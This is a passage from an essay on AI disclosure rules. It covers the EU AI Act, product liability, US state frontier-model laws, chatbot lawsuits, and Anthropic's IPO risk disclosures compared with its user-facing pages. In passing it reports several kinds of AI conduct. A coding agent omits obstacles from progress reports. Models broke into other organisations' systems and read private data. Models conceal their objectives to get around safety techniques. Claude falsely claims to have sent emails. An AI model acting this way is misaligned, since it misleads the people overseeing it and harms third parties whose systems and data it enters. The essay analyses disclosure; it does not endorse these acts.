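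Article 13 will require the developer to give deployers instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it or put people at risk, and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people. A developer in DeepMind's position would have had to mention the Spectralis scans. A generic warning such as "may be inaccurate in some cases" would be hard to defend as a description of known circumstances.

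Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. Deployers who have reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend its use. Under Article 14, the system must also allow its overseers to understand its limitations. These rules should leave the operator informed, but no article requires anyone to give her the instructions.

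Article 72 makes developers collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. Article 73 makes them report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them, or within ten if someone has died. A doctor who deletes a wrong medicine before it does harm hasn't witnessed a serious incident, so the aviation-style reports that catch near misses would still have to be voluntary. Neither article requires the developer to warn its other customers. Article 20 does, but only if the developer has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's rules. (Software that merely drafts notes may not count as high-risk in the first place.)

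Since August 2025, the EU has required companies that release new general-purpose models to give firms building on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Models under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk", so the requirement doesn't cover many of the open-weight models whose model cards turned out to be thin.

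American state laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, deal mainly with catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The largest developers must also summarize in it their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They can leave out details that would endanger trade secrets or security. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

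| Law | Who informs whom | Is the operator included? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer informs the deployer | Only if the deployer passes it on |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer informs the developer and authorities of risks | She must have suitable training, with no set content |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | The developer collects data and informs authorities of serious incidents | No |
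| AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's developer informs firms that build on it | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer informs the public and the state | Only as a member of the public |

None of these laws gives the operator a direct right to a list of known failures. That omission is defensible for a large hospital, which can turn technical instructions into a short lesson better than the developer can. It works less well for a small clinic, or for a programmer who chose the coding agent herself. Because the state laws focus on disasters, a developer could comply with both without disclosing that its agent leaves obstacles out of progress reports.

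### How lawsuits encourage warnings, and too many of them

Even where no law specifically requires a warning, a company may be liable for failing to give one. In American law, the injured person generally has to show that the company knew or should have known of a danger, that it didn't adequately warn of it, and that a better warning would have prevented the harm. Because this includes dangers the company should have known about, it can't always escape liability by choosing not to test.

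If the appointment software's maker had measured a 7.5% error rate when relatives speak, a patient would have little trouble proving that the company knew about the problem. It would be harder to prove that a warning would have made a difference. If the doctor never opened the manual, a better warning in it wouldn't have helped, and the patient would have to argue that the company should have put the warning on the screen.

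A warning can be legally adequate without reaching everyone at risk. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, American courts usually let the maker warn the doctor instead of the patient. Some courts also let a supplier rely on an informed business customer to warn its own workers, if that is reasonable. An AI developer could similarly argue that warning a hospital is enough, although the law on AI agents is still unsettled. Anthropic tells investors that customers might sue it over an agent's actions even if they configured and supervised the agent themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

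The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, explicitly including software and AI, that go on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury, or certain damage to property or data, have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. They don't have to prove that the maker was careless. Businesses can't claim under the directive, so a hospital couldn't use it to recover its own losses.

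The directive also weakens two reasons for secrecy. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to produce relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. A developer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so it gains nothing by not looking. In principle, developers also remain responsible for defects that their own software updates introduce.

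Courts have only begun to apply product liability law to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims, including failure to warn, to proceed against Character.AI. The mother of a teenager who had died by suicide brought the suit. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what the company had known.

In August 2025, the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his death that April, alleging that the company knew of dangers in ChatGPT and failed to warn about them. OpenAI denies responsibility. On the day they sued, it published a post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A parent could act on this information, because a long conversation is something they can recognise. A central question for a failure-to-warn claim is when OpenAI learned of this problem and what it had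 told users by then.

Fear of such claims can improve warnings, but it can also produce too many. Adding a sentence to the manual costs a company almost nothing, while leaving one out could lose it a case. The extra sentences burden the reader. A doctor who reads 20 warnings at random from a manual of 200 has a 10% chance of seeing the one about relatives, whereas she would be certain to see it if the manual had only 20.

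Vague warnings are attractive for the same reason. "Output may contain errors" covers every error, including ones the company hasn't found, whereas a precise warning covers only one and proves that the company knew about it. But American courts can rule a warning inadequate if it is too vague or hard to find, and according to the EU directive's recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

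### What Anthropic told investors and what it told users

Anthropic's prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026 before its initial public offering, shows how long such lists can become. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the filing at 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Reading Anthropic's section would take more than four and a half hours at 250 words a minute.

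Companies often use the risk sections of their SEC filings to avoid shareholder lawsuits, according to Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024). Investors can sue over an important risk the company omitted, but not over an unnecessary one it included. Even a long list of risks may not be frank. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate and thinks Anthropic's plays down the danger despite its length.

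Securities law also pushes companies towards specific disclosures, because American courts have found that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility after it has already happened. Some of Anthropic's statements are specific. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that the company disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In one case, a model gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information.

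Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned.

In her documentation newsletter, *This Week In AI Docs* (2026), Brittney Ball checked whether such facts also reach users. She chose six risks from the prospectus that could change a decision by a user, parent or business customer, and looked for them on Anthropic's help, privacy and research pages. A disclosure scored 2 if the page for the people concerned included the same specific fact, 1 if they got a weaker version or would have to find it on a research page, and 0 if she found it only in the prospectus. Anthropic scored 6 out of 12, with a 2 for its disclosure about made-up answers,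 four 1s and one 0.

In one of her examples, a parent who looks up Anthropic's age rules finds a description of the systems that detect users under 18, while investors learn from the prospectus that minors have got past those systems. The second fact is more useful to a parent deciding how closely to supervise a child.

The score is only a rough guide. Ball chose the six risks and graded them alone, and a different six could have changed the result. She doesn't list Anthropic's system cards, where the company publishes many of its test results, among the pages she searched. Under her rule, a detailed research post gets only one point, because a user who never finds it learns nothing from it. That seems fair for a test of whether information reaches users, but it means a low score doesn't show that Anthropic hid anything.

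Users sometimes get a more practical warning than many model cards give. Anthropic's help page *Claude is producing links that don’t work* (2026) explains that Claude may falsely claim to have sent an email or created a document when it isn't connected to the tools needed to do so. A user who reads this can check her sent folder. The page gives no error rate, but it identifies the behaviour and the condition under which it occurs. For businesses that build on Claude, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends remedies such as explicitly allowing the model to answer "I don't know".

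The prospectus says little about the people who supervise AI at work. Chakravorti found one mention of over-reliance and none of the loss of human skills, although the prospectus does acknowledge that oversight can fail under pressure to be productive. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document on risks to the public, including who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He runs a register of AI harms that would feed into such a document, so he isn't a neutral judge of the need for it. His questions are good, but the hospital or software firm that employs the operators would have to answer most of them, because Anthropic doesn't decide how long a nurse or programmer gets for each check.
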